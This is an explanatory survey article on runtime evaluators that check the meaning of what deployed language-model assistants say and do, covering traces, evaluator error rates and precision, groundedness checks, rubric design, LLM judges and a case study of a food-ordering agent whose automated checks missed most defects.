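# Runtime evaluators for the semantic behaviour of deployed language-model systems

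## What a runtime evaluator is and how its errors are counted

A runtime evaluator is software that judges the meaning of what a language-model system receives, says or does while real people are using it. It gives its verdict during the conversation or soon after. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text, now answer customers' questions, summarise documents and carry out tasks such as placing orders. The companies that run them want to know when an answer is wrong, breaks a policy or describes an action that never happened. Many evaluators are language models with written grading instructions, while others are small classifiers or ordinary code.

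A runtime evaluator judges the whole working system. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) contrasts this with well-known benchmarks, which test a model offline, on a prepared set of cases outside live use. A deployed system also includes prompts, templates, gateways and human reviewers, and a fault can start in any of them. If someone deletes a page from a shop's returns policy, the system's answers about returns may go wrong even though the model has not changed since it passed its tests. Offline tests would not reveal the fault until someone reran them with the new policy.

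Runtime verification, which is older than language models, checks a program as it runs. A monitor compares the program's events with a formal rule about their order, for instance that no cancellation may come before a confirmation. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes placing such monitors around language models as guards. Some would filter forbidden words or patterns, while others would enforce the rules of a particular domain or try to anticipate a violation. But a formal rule needs events with definite names, so something has to interpret a sentence like "yeah, go on then" and decide whether it counts as a confirmation before the monitor can apply the rule.

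### Semantic and operational checks

Operators of ordinary software monitor latency (how long a reply takes), availability, throughput and error rates. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. They point out that a machine-learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while those responses become less relevant or less safe.

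Suppose an online shop's assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day. A customer asks to return headphones after 40 days, but the shop accepts returns only within 30 days. The assistant tells the customer that a full refund is on its way. The reply arrives in under a second, without an error code and in the data format the website expects, so it passes every operational check. Only a check that compares the reply with the returns policy will find the error.

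Format checks belong with the operational checks, even though they look at the output itself. Code can confirm that an order number has eight digits, but not that it is the order the customer meant. The shop still needs both operational and semantic checks, since a correct answer that takes ninety seconds to arrive is also a failure.

### One interaction, from message to verdict

Suppose a customer has two open orders, one for a kettle and one for a toaster, and asks a shop's assistant to cancel the kettle. The assistant looks up her orders with a tool, a function in the shop's software that the model can call. It then retrieves the cancellation policy, calls the cancellation tool with an order number, receives a result, and tells her that the order is cancelled.

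The shop's software stores these steps as a trace. *AI Evals*, a guide for engineers by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar on hamel.dev, defines a trace as the complete record of messages, tool calls and retrieved data, from the user's first query to the final response, and notes that vendors of monitoring tools use the word in varying ways. The evaluator takes the trace and a rubric, the written criteria for the property being evaluated. For an order-cancellation assistant, Husain and Shankar suggest checking whether it selected the correct order and whether it waited for the cancellation tool to succeed before telling the user that the order was cancelled. Both checks depend on the middle of the trace, because the closing sentence to the customer could be identical whether the tool succeeded, failed or never ran.

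Sometimes even the trace is not enough to show what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An assistant may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

The verdict is usually a label such as pass or fail, perhaps with a score and a written reason. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does as it runs, has fields for the name of the evaluation, the label and a free-text explanation. The shop's options for acting on a bad verdict depend on when it arrives.

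An inline evaluator gives its verdict before the reply or action takes effect. In the kettle case, it could run when the message comes in, before the cancellation tool runs, or before the reply goes out. The check before the tool call matters most here, because the shop may already have cancelled the toaster by the time there is a reply to inspect. Inline checks add delay, as AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains for Amazon's Bedrock service, which can send a reply to the user in pieces as the model writes it. In the default, synchronous mode, the filters hold back each piece until the scan finishes, so the user waits a little longer.

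An asynchronous evaluator reads the record afterwards, so it cannot save the toaster order. But it can take more time, use a larger model, and look at the rest of the conversation, including the customer's annoyed message two minutes later. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a monitoring layer that works this way, analysing the telemetry of a finished run without making the user wait. A bad verdict can then lead to an alert, a case for a human reviewer, a repair such as reinstating the toaster order, or just another defect in the day's count.

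Real systems mix the two. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes its internal Safety Reasoner, a model that reasons about a written policy. Because the model is slow, smaller and faster classifiers choose which content it assesses. In some circumstances it runs asynchronously so that the user gets a quick reply, and OpenAI can still intervene if it detects unsafe content. Whether such a check counts as inline depends on the effect it is meant to prevent. A verdict that arrives half a second late can still cut off the rest of a reply, but it may be too late to stop a payment.

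### Why there is usually no reference answer

In an offline test, the person who wrote the question knows what a good answer looks like. Anthropic advises developers to create a reference solution for each task, a known working output that passes every check, partly to prove that the task is solvable. Live traffic has no reference solutions, because customers ask new questions and having the shop's staff write the right reply to each one would largely remove the need for the assistant.

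Naveed and colleagues describe ground-truth labels in production that arrive late, never arrive, or disappear because of the corrective action itself. For example, once an evaluator has blocked a cancellation, the shop can no longer see whether the customer would have complained about it.

So a live evaluator mostly works without a reference. It checks whether the trace satisfies the rubric, for example whether the retrieved policy supports the promise in the reply. *From Text to Voice* (2026) tested how the lack of a reference affects scores for tool calls. Language models acting as judges scored the outputs of three other models twice, once with the correct tool call in view and once without it. The ranking of the three models stayed broadly the same, which suggests that scores without a reference can still help compare two versions of an assistant. But those scores were consistently higher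 for all three models. The paper suggests that judges that can see the reference may mark down small deviations from it, which would make the lower scores partly too strict. The gap could also arise if judges without a reference are too lenient. Either way, a 95% pass rate on live traffic is not directly comparable to a 95% pass rate on a test set with reference answers.

### Where NIST places this work

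Semantic evaluators are one part of post-deployment monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, defines post-deployment as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation. It defines monitoring as "any type of measurement", such as tracking, evaluation, data collection or information gathering, whether or not it is continuous. It covers only the system and the components the system immediately interacts with, not wider matters such as how fast AI is spreading through the economy.

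Three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers produced six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented shop.

| Category | What it measures | What a semantic evaluator could contribute at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Whether answers match the shop's documents and the assistant does what the customer asked |
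| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Nothing directly; this is the job of latency and error counts |
| Human factors | Interactions between people and the system, including output quality and transparency | Whether a reply is clear, and candid about what the assistant cannot do |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Whether a message tries to talk the assistant out of its instructions |
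| Compliance | Adherence to laws, regulations, standards and guidelines | Whether a reply about refunds respects consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide downstream effects | Very little, since a verdict on one conversation does not reveal effects on a population |

Functionality is the category that best fits semantic evaluators. Human factors, security and compliance each contain some questions that depend on what a text means, and many that do not. Rao and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. The headphone refund, for example, is a functional fault, and it is also a compliance matter if the promise legally binds the shop. Rao and colleagues also list the lack of high-quality reference data as a barrier to functionality monitoring in particular, so semantic evaluators' verdicts are hard to check in the category they serve best.

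### Four outcomes and four measures

Evaluators make mistakes, and their developers often don't publish measurements of how many. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, and found that 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had an offline or controlled one, and nine had an evaluation in live production. These figures cover all kinds of machine learning, but they write that the gap is particularly evident for generative AI, which includes language models.

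A positive here means a defect, because the evaluator is looking for defects, just as a positive medical test indicates disease. Some papers count a good answer as the positive instead, which swaps sensitivity and specificity, so it is worth checking which convention a paper uses before comparing figures.

Each verdict then has one of four outcomes. The evaluator can flag a real defect (a true positive) or miss one (a false negative), and it can flag an acceptable conversation (a false positive) or rightly leave it alone (a true negative). Four measures follow:

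- Prevalence is the true share of conversations that contain a defect.
- Sensitivity is the share of real defects that the evaluator flags.
- Specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it leaves unflagged.
- Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are real defects.

Suppose 1% of the shop's 100,000 daily conversations are defective, and its evaluator has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The evaluator flags 800 of the 1,000 defective conversations and wrongly flags 3% of the 99,000 acceptable ones, or 2,970.

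| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable | 2,970 | 96,030 | 99,000 |
| Total | 3,770 | 96,230 | 100,000 |

Precision is 800 divided by 3,770, or about 21%. Nearly four flags in five are false alarms, from an evaluator that is right about 97% of acceptable conversations. The cause is the size of the two groups: 3% of a very large number is more than 80% of a small one. In general,

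precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well an evaluator finds defects. This evaluator gives the correct verdict on 96,830 conversations, or 96.8%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99% and find no defects.

Because the formula includes prevalence, precision changes with the share of conversations that are defective. With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would be about 75% if a tenth of conversations were defective and under 3% if one in a thousand were. Husain and Shankar recommend that a test set for a language-model judge include, where possible, 30 to 50 passing and 30 to 50 failing examples. This is sensible because a random sample of 100 conversations from the shop would contain only about one defect. However, the shop's evaluator would show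 a precision of about 96% on a test set split evenly between good and bad conversations, and its precision on live traffic would be much lower.

When defects are rare, reducing false alarms raises precision more than improving detection does. Perfect sensitivity would raise the shop's precision only from 21% to 25%, while raising specificity from 0.97 to 0.99 would bring it to 45%. For half of the flags to be real defects, specificity would have to be about 0.992.

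Error rates also depend on the unit being counted. The shop's specificity of 0.97 applies to whole conversations. If it applied to single messages, and the errors were independent, a faultless conversation of ten messages would have about a 26% chance of at least one false flag.

The effect of a precision of 21% depends on how the evaluator is deployed. If it runs asynchronously and a person spends two minutes on each flag, the shop needs about 126 hours of review a day, including 99 hours on conversations with nothing wrong in them. If it runs inline and blocks every conversation it flags, it would interrupt 2,970 customers a day whose conversations were fine, and would still miss 200 defective conversations.

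## What it checks and what evidence each check needs

An evaluator cannot answer a question without the necessary evidence, however well it judges language. In the kettle case, that evidence was the order number in the tool call. The table sorts semantic checks by the minimum evidence needed to decide them and gives an invented defect as an example for each.

| Evidence needed | What it can settle | A defect at the shop |
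|---|---|---|
| One reply | Language, tone, harmful content | The assistant insults a customer |
| A reply and its sources | Groundedness | The assistant promises a refund that the returns policy rules out |
| Several turns | Basket contents, what "it" refers to | A customer removes a lamp, and the assistant's next summary still lists it |
| A full trace with tool calls | Required steps, authorised actions | The assistant issues a refund without checking eligibility |
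| Many conversations together | Rates and recurring faults | Refusals triple in a week |

The simplest checks need only the text of one reply and perhaps a fixed setting, such as the customer's language. Other checks on a single reply need evidence from outside it. For example, the evaluator needs the customer's basket to check whether "Your total is £42" is correct.

### Groundedness: a reply and its sources

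Groundedness is whether the sources given to the system support the claims in its answer. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* introduces a public benchmark for testing whether a context paragraph logically supports a statement. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) follows the benchmark's convention that a claim is unsupported if the document does not entail it, even if the claim is true. Checking groundedness suits live evaluation because the trace contains the retrieved documents.

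Most answers contain several claims, so a language model usually splits the answer into claims first, and then a model tests each one against the source. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 split the answers and GPT-5.4 tested the claims. Claude's instructions were to put one factual assertion in each claim, replace pronouns so that the claim made sense alone, and skip framing and hedges. *VeriGraph* (2026) uses similar prompts and checks both whether the evidence is relevant to each claim and whether it is enough to support it.

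Suppose a customer writes that her headphones arrived 20 days ago, she has opened the box, and she would like to return them. The assistant retrieves this policy: "Customers can return most items within 30 days of delivery. Headphones must be unopened unless they are faulty. We refund the purchase price within 10 working days of receiving the item. We do not refund delivery charges." The assistant then answers: "Good news! We accept most returns within 30 days of delivery. We'll refund the purchase price and your delivery charge within 10 working days of receiving the item, and return postage is free."

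| Claim | What the policy has on it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The shop accepts most returns within 30 days of delivery | The first sentence states this | Supported |
| The shop refunds the purchase price within 10 working days of receiving the item | The third sentence states this | Supported |
| The shop refunds the delivery charge | The fourth sentence rules this out | Contradicted |
| Return postage is free | Nothing | Unsupported |

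Return postage may well be free, but the assistant had no basis for the promise.

This result can be counted by claim or by answer. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), a study of systems that answer legal questions from retrieved documents, reports both the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, which here would be two in four, and the share of answers with at least one such claim. Stricter versions of both figures count only contradictions, which here would be one claim in four. A system that writes long answers can have a low rate by claim and a high rate by answer, so a groundedness figure is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which measure it uses.

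The worst fault in the reply is that "Good news!" implies the customer can return the headphones even if they work. She has opened the box, so she can return them only if they are faulty. None of the four claims includes this implication, because a model that follows the splitting instructions discards "Good news!" as framing. If the assistant had left out the delivery charge and the postage, the answer would be fully grounded and would still mislead her. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) treats this as a separate type of failure, in which a passage supports a claim locally but a missing condition defeats it. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) likewise notes that a grounded answer may fail to answer the question.

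Claim-by-claim checking is poorly suited to finding omissions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that judges with a detailed rubric for the whole answer outperform claim-by-claim judges on tasks where completeness matters. The shop would therefore want a second check on whether the reply states every policy condition that applies to this customer.

Splitting a response into claims can also introduce errors. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims from 15 responses by hand. They found one claim that misstated the response and three that the splitter had missed. That is a very good result, but the responses were encyclopaedia-like texts. Existing benchmarks contain many worse claims. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "This is not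 considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" is. In the same study, a language model read benchmark claims without their documents and judged about 42% ambiguous or impossible to verify.

Ordinary code can do a rough version of the whole job. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) describes a testing tool that extracts order-style identifiers, quotations and numbers of two or more digits from an answer and looks for the same strings in the tool results. The check takes a few millionths of a second. It would pass the headphone reply, because the only numbers in the reply, 30 and 10, both appear in the policy. Gupta acknowledges that a matching string may refer to something else and that the check may miss an unquoted paraphrase.

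#### How accurate current evaluators are

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested a checker that asks two or three models questions about each claim and counts evidence against the claim only when two of them agree. On 29,320 claims from the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact, its balanced accuracy was 79.5%, level with the best system on the public leaderboard in November 2026. That figure is the average of two rates: the checker flagged 77.2% of unsupported claims (sensitivity) and accepted 81.9% of supported ones (specificity). Hobbs and Hinson use the two terms the other way round, because they count a supported claim as the positive. They sell the checker, but they have released its predictions so that others can recompute the score.

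These figures are averages over very different material. On RAGTruth, a dataset built from systems that answer with retrieved documents, sensitivity was 90.8% and specificity was 84.9%. Only about 8% of the claims were unsupported, so precision works out to about one in three. On news articles paired with summaries of several sentences, the checker caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims. These summaries were mostly right but had one wrong detail, such as two sides being swapped.

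The chance of a false flag grows with the number of claims in an answer, as it does with the number of messages in a conversation. At the average specificity, and again assuming independent errors, an answer with four supported claims would have about a 55% chance of at least one false flag. That is too high for an inline check that blocks every flagged answer.

Balanced accuracy can hide how often an evaluator passes unsupported claims, which is the error that matters most to the shop. Do Rosario and Atef gave the same 495 claims to GPT-6 Astra and to Jev, a model that returns a label and a probability but no text. The two had nearly the same balanced accuracy (73.8% and 73.3%), but Astra passed 14% of the unsupported claims and Jev passed 23%. Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims and Jev about five cents. If each of the shop's 100,000 daily conversations contained four claims, checking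 them all would cost about $3,600 a day with Astra and $19 with Jev. Whether the extra detection is worth the money depends on what a wrong promise costs the shop, which a benchmark cannot measure.

Some of the measured errors come from wrong or ambiguous examples in the benchmarks. Seo and colleagues took 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact, used language models to pick out suspicious labels, and inspected 344 examples by hand. They judged 117 labels wrong (6.7% of the total) and 159 examples ambiguous (9.1%). In one ambiguous case, the verdict depended on knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. Another kind involved rounding, such as a claim that gives 1000 when the document gives 1000.3. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases, a small specialised checker fell from second place to fifth. A lead of a point or two near the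 top of such a leaderboard is therefore a weak reason to choose an evaluator.

### Several turns and full traces

Some checks need evidence from several turns. If a customer asks about a blue kettle, then a red one, then whether the first is dishwasher-safe, and then writes "I'll take it", an evaluator needs all four messages to judge whether the assistant ordered the right kettle. Checking the order of events, such as whether confirmation came before payment, also requires several turns. To check the basket's contents, the evaluator must either add up every change since the conversation began or have the shop's own record.

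Some faults are visible in the tool calls but not in the conversation. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured what an evaluator loses when it can't see the tool calls. In a simulated support desk, a scripted agent always verified the customer, looked up the order, read the policy and checked eligibility before refunding or escalating. Software then inserted a single fault into each of several copies of these correct runs, giving 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones. Four of the six fault types, including a refund without the eligibility check, left the final reply unchanged.

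A 14-billion-parameter model could not detect these faults from the request and reply alone. It flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type, but flagged the clean originals at the same rate. When the same model was shown every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. The instruction also mattered. When the model was shown every step but asked only about the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and clean runs fell from 100 points to 69.

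Even with the full trace, the step-by-step judge missed some faults. One fault type added an invented promise to the reply, in one of four wordings. The judge flagged one wording every time but caught the other three in only one of 42 cases. A team that checks each step would still need a separate groundedness check on the reply. Both local models in the study were small, and Mohammadi inserted the faults artificially, so a current frontier model could do better or worse on natural faults. A stronger model would not change the reply-only judge's zero, because no model can distinguish two identical inputs.

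Evidence of an error is often available before a real system fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A separate evaluator with access to that evidence might have acted on it. These figures rely on a language model's annotations, which are weaker support than human ones.

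A trace can also fail when the result is right. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 simulated customer-service tasks in areas such as banking, insurance and healthcare. Of 840 runs, 582 ended with the correct business result, such as a dispute filed for the right transaction. But 466 of those broke at least one process requirement, such as giving the customer a notice required by regulation. Code checked the order of events and the agent's permissions, and a language model checked requirements that depend on meaning. The language-model check alone rejected 329 of the 466, the code check alone rejected 38, and both rejected 99.

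The size of that gap depends on how strict the requirements are. Some came from an institution's usual workflow rather than from regulation, and Yu and colleagues do not present a failed check as a finding of illegality. In Gupta's example of the same difficulty, an agent is allowed to use only a direct catalogue lookup, but it searches the catalogue first and then gives a correct, grounded description of the product. The workflow's owner has to decide whether the extra search is a defect, because nothing in the trace can settle the question.

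Other faults appear only across many conversations. If the shop's assistant refused 2% of return requests last week and 6% this week, each refusal might be defensible on its own trace. An evaluator can label each conversation as a refusal or not, without passing or failing it, and the shop can then compare the rates. The pattern across conversations also helps with diagnosis. The study of legal systems looked at whether faulty claims were concentrated in a few answers or spread evenly, which would call for different repairs even at the same overall rate.

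### Turning a requirement into a rubric item

Two people could apply the requirement "The assistant should handle cancellations properly" to the same trace and disagree about whether it was met. *KWBench* (2026) reports an OpenAI finding that language models judge specific claims, such as whether a response contains an apology, more accurately than overall quality. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives rules for writing specific evaluation criteria. Each criterion should cover one aspect, be true or false, and contain the information needed to apply it. "Mentions the capital city of Canada" fails the last rule because it does not name Ottawa.

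Live traffic makes that last rule harder to follow, since the person writing the rubric cannot know which order a future customer will want to cancel. The item has to point to the place in the trace where the answer will be. For the shop, the two cancellation checks that Husain and Shankar suggest might become the first and last of these items, with one on the customer's agreement between them:

- The order number in the cancellation call belongs to the item that the customer asked to cancel.
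- The customer agreed to the cancellation before the assistant called the tool.
- The reply describes the order as cancelled only if the tool returned a success message.

Yu and colleagues turned regulations into 53 "rule cards", each of which connects a legal provision to the conditions under which it applies, the behaviour it requires, the evidence to look for in the trace, and a criterion. One card covers Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments. If a customer reports an error orally and the bank requires written confirmation, the bank must say so and give an address at the time of the report. The benchmark instead checks that this notice comes before the agent asks the customer to confirm the draft dispute, because the trace records that request. Making a requirement decidable often means choosing a substitute like this, and the choice deserves review by someone who knows the original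 rule. Software engineers reviewed these cards, without independent legal validation.

The judge in CXBENCH returns a finding for each rule, with five fields. For the toaster that the shop's assistant cancelled by mistake, a finding might look like this:

| Field | Meaning | Invented contents |
|---|---|---|
| `rule_id` | The requirement | `cancelled_order_matches_request` |
| `passed` | The verdict | `false` |
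| `severity` | Critical, major or minor | `critical` |
| `seq` | The place in the trace | `7` |
| `evidence` | The grounds for the verdict | The customer asked to cancel the kettle, but the call at step 7 has the toaster's order number |

The last two fields let a reviewer go straight to step 7 and check whether they agree with the finding. Severity does not affect the overall result, since any failed finding makes the judge's verdict a fail, but the shop could use it to decide which cases a person looks at first.

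Yu and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with one expert's labels on 120 traces. They report the results with either process failure or compliance as the positive class. With failure as the positive class, the judge flagged 83 of 93 failing traces and wrongly flagged 4 of 27 compliant ones, which gives a sensitivity of 89%, a specificity of 85% and a precision of 95%. The precision is this high partly because more than three quarters of the traces were failures. If only 1% were failures, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision under 6%. The team had also used these traces to refine the judge, so it might do worse on new ones.

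Clearer wording in a rubric can make language-model judges agree more with each other without bringing them detectably closer to human experts, so human labels are needed to check whether the rubric has improved. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, split rubrics into smaller criteria and had another model rewrite the ones on which five language-model judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, but agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

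### A food-ordering agent and its three-category rubric

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, show what can happen when the evidence, the rubric and the response to a bad verdict do not fit together. The Lumivate researchers studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, tested for a Singapore coffee brand with English- and Mandarin-speaking customers. The agent searches the menu, fills a basket and places an order once the customer confirms. The paper describes it as a production system, but software generated the conversations in the study. For each conversation, which the paper calls a round, the software sampled a language, a length of five to nine user messages, and a scenario such as a large group order or a cancellation.

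An LLM judge and an automated release gate assessed each round. The judge gave a pass or fail in three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation) and could add a free-text note about a suspected bug. The gate separately gave the verdict that could block a release.

For the human review, an analyst read the full conversations and tool calls, and recorded a "pattern" only when the same behaviour recurred across several rounds, scenarios or languages. In the third and largest batch, each scenario family had one reviewer, and a second, sceptical reviewer tried to refute every finding. Of 147 suspected issues, 85 survived. The paper calls the second reviewer "prompted", so it is unclear how much of the work a language model did.

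| Batch | Confirmed by review | Caught automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 166–196 | 9 patterns | 2 of the 9 |
| Rounds 166–265 | 23 defects, and 7 further patterns | 0 of the 23 defects |
| Rounds 1–160 of a new set | 14 further patterns | No figure given |

The samples are small, with 95% confidence intervals of 6% to 55% for 2 out of 9 and 0% to 14% for 0 out of 23. The rounds in the first row are part of the second batch, in which the gate flagged nothing, so the gate can hardly have made the two catches the paper credits to it. They may have come from a log that records a case whenever the judge marks one of its three categories as failed.

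#### Three causes

The release gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a round only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, it failed 121, all because the agent gave no response. The result of 0 out of 23 is therefore evidence about how the company connected its software, and very little evidence about how well a language model can find defects.

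The rubric also had no category for 15 of the 30 confirmed fault patterns. Eight of these concerned the basket or what the customer was referring to, three concerned safeguards such as the confirmation step, two concerned recovery after a problem, and two concerned safety, including allergens. In a set of 220 rounds, the judge wrote a suspected-bug note on 125. By the paper's keyword count, 114 of these notes described a problem with confirmation or the basket, and the judge scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. Someone searching the scores for basket faults would therefore have missed them, because they were recorded as problems with the brand's tone.

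The third cause Zhang and colleagues propose is narrow context. In one scenario, the customer mentions a dairy allergy partway through and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. An evaluator can judge the response only by checking the allergy against the items already in the basket. In another, "confirm my order" refers to a proposal made three messages earlier, before two questions about caffeine. Zhang and colleagues rate the judge's detection as medium for an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, low for phantom items in the basket, and close to none for references to an old proposal.

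The evidence for this last cause is the weakest. The ratings are given in words, without counts, and no experiment varied how much of the conversation the judge received. The paper also says in one place that the judge scored the transcript and in another that it scored only the last turn. Mohammadi's experiment, which did vary the evidence, supports the general point better.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the missing categories and the disconnected gate explain most of the misses, since the judge's notes often described the right kind of problem. That is plausible, but nobody compared the 114 notes with human labels, so some may be false alarms. The judge flagged a possible bug in 57% of conversations, so simply connecting it to the gate could block many good ones.

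#### Limits of the study

All the data come from one company, one coffee brand and one judge with one rubric. The generated conversations deliberately include many long and awkward scenarios, and Zhang and colleagues expect the gate to do relatively better on ordinary traffic. The "one in five" in the title is a running estimate of about 18% of patterns, pooled over batches. It cannot be combined with the 0 out of 23, because a pattern is a recurring behaviour and a defect is a single logged fault. There is also no way to correct a measured defect rate of zero into an estimate of the true rate.

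The human labels are also imperfect. A single analyst identified the 23 defects. In a separate exercise, two people labelled the same 80 rounds without seeing the judge's output, and they agreed on 72. One found defects in 15 rounds and the other in nine, and most of their disagreements were over real defects that one of them had missed. The review therefore probably missed some defects too. If the gate also missed them, the automated catch rate would be even lower.

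Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing categories, connecting them to the gate, and giving the judge the state of the basket before and after each turn. They predict that adding the categories alone would correct the labels on safeguard failures but catch few faults that span several turns. They have not tested any of these changes.

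## How a verdict is produced

Once an evaluator has the right evidence and a rubric item it can decide, it needs a method for turning them into a verdict. An LLM judge reads the trace and writes an assessment. A safeguard classifier estimates the probability that a piece of text breaks a policy. Other methods use the internal activations of the assistant's own model, or measure how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question several times. Runtime verification applies a formal rule to a sequence of labelled events.

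| Mechanism | Input | Output | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Rubric and trace | A label and a reason | One or more calls to a large model | Passes a confident reply that is wrong |
| Safeguard classifier | A message or exchange, and a policy | A probability | One pass through a smaller model | Misses violations that depend on earlier steps |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | A score | Very little computation, but full access to the model | Misses cases unlike its training data |
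| Semantic entropy | Several answers to one question | A number, 0 if all the answers agree | Several extra answers | Gives 0 to a consistent error |
| Temporal rule | Labelled events | Satisfied or violated | Very little, once the labels exist | Applies the rule correctly to wrong labels |

### LLM judges

Software puts the rubric, the trace and the required output format into a prompt, sends it to a language model, and extracts the verdict from the reply. The step-by-step judge that Mohammadi tested on the simulated support desk received the desk's written procedure and a list of fault types. It had to return its reasoning first, followed by whether the run was faulty, which step failed, the type of fault and a confidence figure. A language model generates text in order, so its reasoning can affect the verdict only if it comes first. Even then, Mohammadi warns, the written reasoning may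 not reflect how the model decided.

The price depends mostly on the model. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models compare pairs of answers and checked their choices against human preferences. The best setup, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people 71.0% of the time and cost about $0.001 per evaluation. The same method with Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 69.5% of the time and cost about $0.015. At those prices, evaluating each of the shop's 100,000 daily conversations once would cost about $100 a day with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $1,500 with Claude Sonnet 4.

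A model can also be too weak to serve as a judge. In Mohammadi's test, an 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 of the clean ones, so its verdicts did not distinguish between them. Running the 14-billion-parameter judge three times and taking a majority vote added cost without a measurable gain.

Longer traces are harder to judge, even for large models. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested 14 models as judges of research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. Each test paired an original trace or report with a copy that contained one planted fault, and the judge succeeded if it scored the original higher. The faults fell into three groups, and no model succeeded on more than 55% of the pairs in any group. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 19% of pairs with reasoning faults, 53% with tool-use faults and 35% with faults in the report. These figures partly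 reflect how coarse the scores were, because a judge that gave both versions four out of five failed the pair. Judging single steps or passages worked better than giving one score to the whole trace or report, which agrees with Mohammadi's results.

#### What the judge needs to see

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave three judges the same outputs with and without the source material. On LLM-AggreFact, the groundedness benchmark, the judges' balanced accuracy was 56.5–58.7% without the source and 77.5–79.5% with it. Guessing would score 50%. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, yet the best judge without the source scored far below the worst judge with it.

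In one example, a user wanted to know how much it costs on average to build another storey onto a home. The assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three separate runs, which is understandable because declining to guess is often right. When the same judge also saw the passages, it reported that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

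Giving a judge more material does not always improve its verdicts. The most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the sensitivity achieved with the full source. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered sensitivity by 2 to 5 percentage points. In news summarisation, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision gained by showing the judge the article, perhaps because the judge marked down correct summaries that differed from the reference. References did help on questions with a single answer. Kumar and colleagues also numbered the source sentences and required a citation for every complaint, which reduced false complaints only from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

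The shop's judge would therefore do better with the relevant paragraphs of the returns policy than with the whole staff handbook. It should also be able to answer "Unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends. If a trace is missing the cancellation tool's result, "Unknown" is the correct verdict on whether the cancellation succeeded.

Feedback from a badly informed judge can make a system worse. In another of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a model revised its answers using comments from a judge that could not see the instructions. The share of instructions that the answers satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was told to revise but given no comments, the share rose to 87%.

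#### Why a judge can repeat the assistant's errors

Suppose the shop used to accept returns within 60 days, and the assistant's search tool retrieves the old policy. The assistant promises the customer 60 days. The judge compares the promise with the document in the trace, finds that they match, and passes the reply. The groundedness verdict is correct, but the promise is still false because the assistant and the judge relied on the same outdated document.

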